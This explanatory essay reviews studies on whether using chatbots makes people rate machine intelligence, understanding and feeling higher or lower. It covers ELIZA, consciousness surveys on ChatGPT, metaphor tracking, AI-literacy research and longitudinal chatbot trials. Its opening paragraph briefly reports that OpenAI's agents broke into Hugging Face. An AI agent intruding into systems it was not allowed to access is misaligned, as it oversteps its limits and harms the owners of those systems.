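Whether a system is dangerous depends on what it can do, whatever people call it. OpenAI's agents did not need general intelligence by anyone's definition to break into Hugging Face. A person may be right that a model isn't really thinking, but it doesn't follow that the model can't do much harm.

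## Does using AI products make people think more or less of machine intelligence?

Using a chatbot could make people think less of machine intelligence, because the chatbot becomes an everyday tool and makes silly mistakes, or more of it, because the chatbot talks like a person. The evidence weakly favours the second effect, but the answer depends on what people are judging. They may think that a machine is capable, that it understands what they tell it, or that it has feelings, and studies often merge these three judgements. Most people also know AI through one or two products, which may be far behind the most advanced systems.

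### ELIZA and its users

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described ELIZA, a program that could imitate a psychotherapist, largely by turning what people typed into questions. When someone wrote that her boyfriend had made her visit, it asked whether he had. Weizenbaum reported that users began to credit the program with understanding and motives, and he was dismayed by how little it took. He later wrote that very short conversations had caused "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

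The ELIZA effect is the tendency to credit a program with more understanding or feeling than its workings justify. Douglas Hofstadter's example is a cash machine that displays "THANK YOU" at the end of a transaction. A naive customer might think the machine is grateful, although it only displays words a programmer wrote.

Weizenbaum's reports are anecdotes, and his users may have been less deluded than he thought. The sociologist Sherry Turkle noticed that many people avoided questions that would confuse ELIZA, which suggests that they knew its limits and wanted to preserve the illusion. In Weizenbaum's best-known story, his secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to the program. His daughter Miriam later objected that he had treated this as stupidity and missed the secretary's need for an outlet for her feelings. People can confide in a program without mistaking it for a person.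 In the 2025 Turing test, questioners could usually tell ELIZA from a human.

### Do frequent users see more of a mind in ChatGPT?

In July 2023 the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 US adults whether ChatGPT could be conscious and how often they used it. The University of Waterloo reported that people who used ChatGPT more attributed more consciousness to it, and that two-thirds of respondents thought AI tools had some degree of consciousness. Colombatto said that for most of the public, AI consciousness was "already a reality".

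That is too strong, because the two-thirds include everyone who answered above 1 on a scale from 1 to 100, where 1 meant that ChatGPT clearly had no conscious experiences. Someone who answered 3 was probably expressing a faint doubt.

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, put the same question to 410 US adults in July and August 2024. The share who chose 1 was 43%, up from 33% the year before, and the average rating fell from 25.6 to 21.5. Half of respondents gave 6 or less. If ordinary use steadily convinced people that ChatGPT was conscious, ratings should have risen as more people used it. The researchers suspect that the drop came from differences between the two samples.

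The link with chatbot use did not reappear either. Respondents reported how often they used chatbots, digital assistants such as Siri, and companion apps such as Replika, on an eight-step scale from never to more than once a day. For each step up in companion app use, respondents attributed an average of 4.5 more points of consciousness to ChatGPT, after allowing for their use of the other two products. That adds up to a difference of more than 30 points between people who never used companion apps and those who used them more than once a day. Each step up in chatbot use went with only 0.3 more points (95% confidence interval −1.0 to 1.6).

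Companies design companion apps to seem caring, so using them may lead people to see feelings in other programs too. But people who readily see minds in machines are also more likely to want a machine as a friend.

The experiment was also a small test of whether mistakes lower people's opinion of AI. Respondents guessed which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw what they believed was ChatGPT's answer, and could then change their own. The answers came from earlier participants and were right only 62% of the time, about as often as the respondents' own first guesses. People who rated ChatGPT after 40 of these questions still gave its intelligence an average of 60 out of 100, compared with 58 among those who rated it beforehand. However, respondents did not find out which answers were right. A plumber who asks a chatbot about plumbing can spot a mistake immediately, and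 seeing it may affect his opinion much more.

### A year of metaphors

Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked about 1,000 new people each month to complete the phrase "AI is like". They collected 11,790 usable answers in 12 months of surveys between May 2023 and August 2024. People most often compared AI to a tool such as a calculator or Swiss Army knife (10%), a brain (10%) or a search engine (9%). Only 2% compared it to a friend, and 0.5% to a thief.

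To measure how human-like each metaphor was, the researchers used a language model to estimate how likely "he" or "she" would be in place of "AI", compared with "it":

A = log [P(he or she) / P(it)]

A metaphor counts as human-like if A is above zero. "AI is a teacher" qualifies because "he is a teacher" is a much more natural sentence than "it is a teacher". The researchers scored each metaphor's warmth and competence by how close its meaning was to lists of warm, cold, competent and incompetent words.

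Over the period, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% and the average warmth score by 41%, while the average competence score fell by 8%. People compared AI more often to teachers, friends and assistants, and less often to computers and search engines. Familiarity could be having both effects, making AI seem more like a person but slightly less able.

The fall in competence is small, though, and the scoring is crude enough to have rated "shoddy thief" as a warm description. Metaphors are also an imperfect guide to belief, since someone who calls AI a teacher may mean only that it explains things well. Because each month's respondents were new, the figures cannot show that anyone changed their mind, or that using AI was the cause. Cheng and colleagues recruited the respondents through Prolific and matched them to the US population by age, gender, education and ethnicity, but they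 may still have had more experience with AI than the public, as Prolific's users tend to.

### Does knowing more make AI less impressive?

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found in seven studies that people who know less about AI are usually more open to it. Most people expect the opposite. When researchers asked 36 executives at a European insurance company which customers they would target with new AI products, all 36 chose those who knew more about AI.

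Their explanation is that AI seems more magical to people who don't know how it works. Suppose a program predicts which jokes people will find funny. Someone who knows little about AI may conclude that it has a sense of humour and feel some awe, while someone who knows more will think of the patterns it found in a large collection of jokes.

In one study, 1,000 people took a 17-question test of AI knowledge and rated several statements about AI. The table gives the average change in each rating, in points, for every extra correct answer:

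| Judgement | Change per extra correct answer |
|---|---|
| AI seems magical | −0.13 |
| AI inspires awe | −0.14 |
| AI is capable | +0.07 |
| Fear of AI's impact on humanity | −0.09 |
| Interest in AI products and services | −0.04 |

People in the study who knew more about AI were less amazed by it but thought it more capable. This counts against the idea, suggested by the AI effect, that understanding AI makes people belittle it. An engineer who calls a chatbot "just statistics" may still rate its abilities higher than a customer who finds it miraculous. But the study didn't compare people's ratings before and after they learned about AI, so it doesn't show how taking a course would change their views.

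The relationship also depends on the task. In another of the studies, people who knew less about AI were more willing to let it do tasks associated with distinctly human qualities, such as humour or emotion, but less willing to let it do other tasks.

Knowledge doesn't necessarily come from use. In a study of 401 people, those who knew less about AI reported using it more in the previous six months. Tully and colleagues asked about five kinds of tool, including writing assistants, image generators and health apps, scored each from 1 ("never") to 5 (weekly) and took the average. On this measure, someone who uses ChatGPT every week and nothing else scores

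(5 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 1.8

while someone who has tried each of the five tools once or twice scores 2. The dabbler therefore counts as the heavier user. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (2026) reanalyses the same data and confirms the overall link, but finds that its meaning changes when the tools are separated. It concludes that this study does not support a general rule that people who know less are more receptive to AI.

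### Following the same people

As with science fiction fans, self-selection could explain any link between use and opinion. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving people a chatbot and asking them the same questions before and after they use it, or several times during use. Colombatto and colleagues cite an experiment in which as few as three answers from ChatGPT led people to attribute more mental abilities to it.

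Google DeepMind ran a longer study, in which 992 people talked to a language model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five consecutive days. For some, the model had access to their earlier conversations; for others, it had their answers to a long questionnaire; and for the rest, it had no information about them. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) report in *Tailored to you* that repeated use affected how competent and useful people found the model, and how close they felt to it, more than personalisation did.

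This is some of the best evidence that people think more of machine intelligence as they become familiar with it, but it has limits. Every participant talked to a model, so there was no control group to show how much ratings would have changed anyway. The study also covers only people who finished all five sessions, and those who disliked the model may have been more likely to drop out. Five days is also too short for the novelty to wear off.

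Akbulut and colleagues also describe an earlier trial by Hannah Rose Kirk and others, in which some participants used chatbots that could draw on previous conversations. Those participants were more likely to see the AI as a friend than as a tool, and saw AI in general as more conscious. The trial did not find that this memory made the chatbots more likeable or engaging.

Some people attribute human qualities to chatbots much more readily than others do. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to talk to the chatbot Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Among the Replika users, those who had most wanted company at the start attributed more human qualities to the chatbot. The researchers measured this wish on the first day, before anyone knew which task they would get,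 so the chatbot cannot have caused it.

Familiarity can also make a chatbot less appealing. Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis had 118 people talk to a chatbot called Mitsuku seven times over three weeks, and reported in 2021 that the users' attraction to it fell. Mitsuku relied on prewritten rules and soon became predictable. Modern chatbots are much better at keeping up a conversation, but people might tire of them too after several months.

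### The product people happen to use

People form their opinion of AI from a small sample of what exists. They may have tried one free chatbot on its default settings, perhaps some time ago. Suppose someone last tried the best available model 18 months ago. If METR's time horizon doubles every seven months, as it did until early 2025, today's frontier is

2^(18/7) ≈ 6

times as far along as the model she remembers. If it doubles every 3.6 months, as in METR's November 2026 estimate, the frontier is 2⁵, or 32, times as far along. Someone who tried a weaker free model would be further behind still.

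Trying a newer model may not correct her impression, because everyday tasks are often too easy to reveal the difference. METR's curve can illustrate this. If β is 0.6, which roughly fits Claude Opus 4.6, the chances of success are as follows:

| Task, in skilled-human time | Model with a 3-hour horizon | Model with a 12-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 90% | 95% |
| 6 hours | 40% | 60% |

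Over 20 five-minute tasks, a user would see about two failures with the older model and one with the newer. She could easily miss the difference or put it down to luck. The difference is much larger on six-hour tasks, but few people give a chatbot that much work. METR's tasks are mostly about software, so the exact figures wouldn't apply to tidying emails, but the improvement would be just as hard to notice.

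Companies also withhold some abilities. In 2026, the public version of GPT-6 Astra did not offer the model's most advanced cyber skills. This is a sensible precaution, but even a paying customer with the latest model can't see one of the main reasons people worry about it. If she asks for help with a cyberattack and the chatbot replies that it can't help, she may mistake the refusal for a lack of ability.

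Surveys seldom record which model people know. Cheng and colleagues asked about eight names, including Claude and its maker, Anthropic, as well as Bard and Gemini, successive names for Google's chatbot. Colombatto and colleagues asked only how often people used chatbots, with several brands as examples. Neither question distinguishes free products from paid ones, so these studies can't show whether paying customers expect more of AI. Frequent users do seem to view AI more favourably. Frequency of use was the best predictor of both trust in AI and willingness to use it in future, among the factors Cheng and colleagues examined. But people can trust current chatbots without having any view on what the next model will be able to do.

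### Are users less worried?

People can be interested in AI products and still fear AI, although everyday use might be expected to make them more comfortable with it. In Tully and colleagues' study of 1,000 people, those who knew less about AI were both more afraid of its impact on humanity and more interested in AI products. Voice-assistant users were more supportive of AI in 2020, but support is a poor measure of worry.

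Differences between age groups seem to contradict the idea that using AI reassures people. In a Pew survey from early 2025, 58% of US adults under 30 had used ChatGPT, compared with 10% of those aged 65 and over. Yet in the ABC poll of October 2026, younger Americans were more likely to call AI bad for society. Cheng and colleagues also found that people over 37 trusted AI more than younger adults did but described it as less competent.

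However, users could still be less negative than non-users of the same age. In the table below, the last row comes from the ABC poll and the other figures are invented:

| | Under 30 | 40 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI | 60% | 20% |
| Users who call AI bad for society | 60% | 45% |
| Non-users who call AI bad for society | 72.5% | 55% |
| Everyone who calls AI bad for society | 65% | 53% |

In this example, AI users are less negative than non-users in both age groups, but the young are more negative overall even though more of them use AI. Something else about being young, such as looking for a first job, would have to explain why they are more negative. Comparing the young with the old therefore can't show whether using AI lowers worry. The young may also not be more worried than the old about losing control of AI, a fear that was less common among young Russians than old ones.

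### Capable, understanding or feeling?

The public separates intelligence from feeling quite sharply. Colombatto and colleagues' respondents gave ChatGPT an average of 59 out of 100 for abilities such as memory, planning and reasoning, but only 12 for states such as happiness, fear and guilt. People who thought it more intelligent were more willing to take its advice about countries, while people who thought it had more feeling were slightly less willing. So a study that measures only how "human-like" people find AI could mix up two beliefs with opposite effects.

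People also seem to use different clues to decide whether a machine is conscious. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which people judged a chatbot's consciousness more by whether it reflected on itself and expressed emotion than by how much it seemed to know. A model can therefore get much better at mathematics without seeming more conscious, and a company can make it seem more conscious by changing the model's tone.

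In May 2024, 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults estimated the chance that AI had subjective experience, meaning that it could perceive and feel things from its own point of view. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, give these medians:

| Estimated chance | AI researchers | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI has subjective experience in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
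| AI has it by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| AI has it by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| AI will never have it | 10% | 25% |

The public's 5% is hard to reconcile with the claim that most people believe AI consciousness is real. It is also close to the researchers' figure, so there is little sign that the public lags behind researchers on this subject.

Using AI products seems more likely to make people think more of machine intelligence than less. The clearest effects are on how useful and companionable people find a chatbot. The evidence on capability is mixed, since the five-day study suggests that use raises people's estimates and the metaphors suggest that it lowers them slightly. Use is strongly linked to believing that AI has feelings only for companion apps, and either could cause the other. The belief that a machine understands was central to the ELIZA effect, but researchers rarely ask about understanding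 separately. Colombatto and colleagues' intelligence score, for example, averages ratings of knowing and reasoning with ratings of memory and communication, so someone who thinks ChatGPT communicates very well but understands nothing could give it the same score as someone who thinks it understands a fair amount.

Merging these judgements can also lead people to underestimate AI. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. Fewer than half of the researchers thought so for any task on the list. Someone who believes this and thinks chatbots feel nothing will conclude that such jobs are safe from them. But chatbots may well feel nothing and still threaten those jobs.
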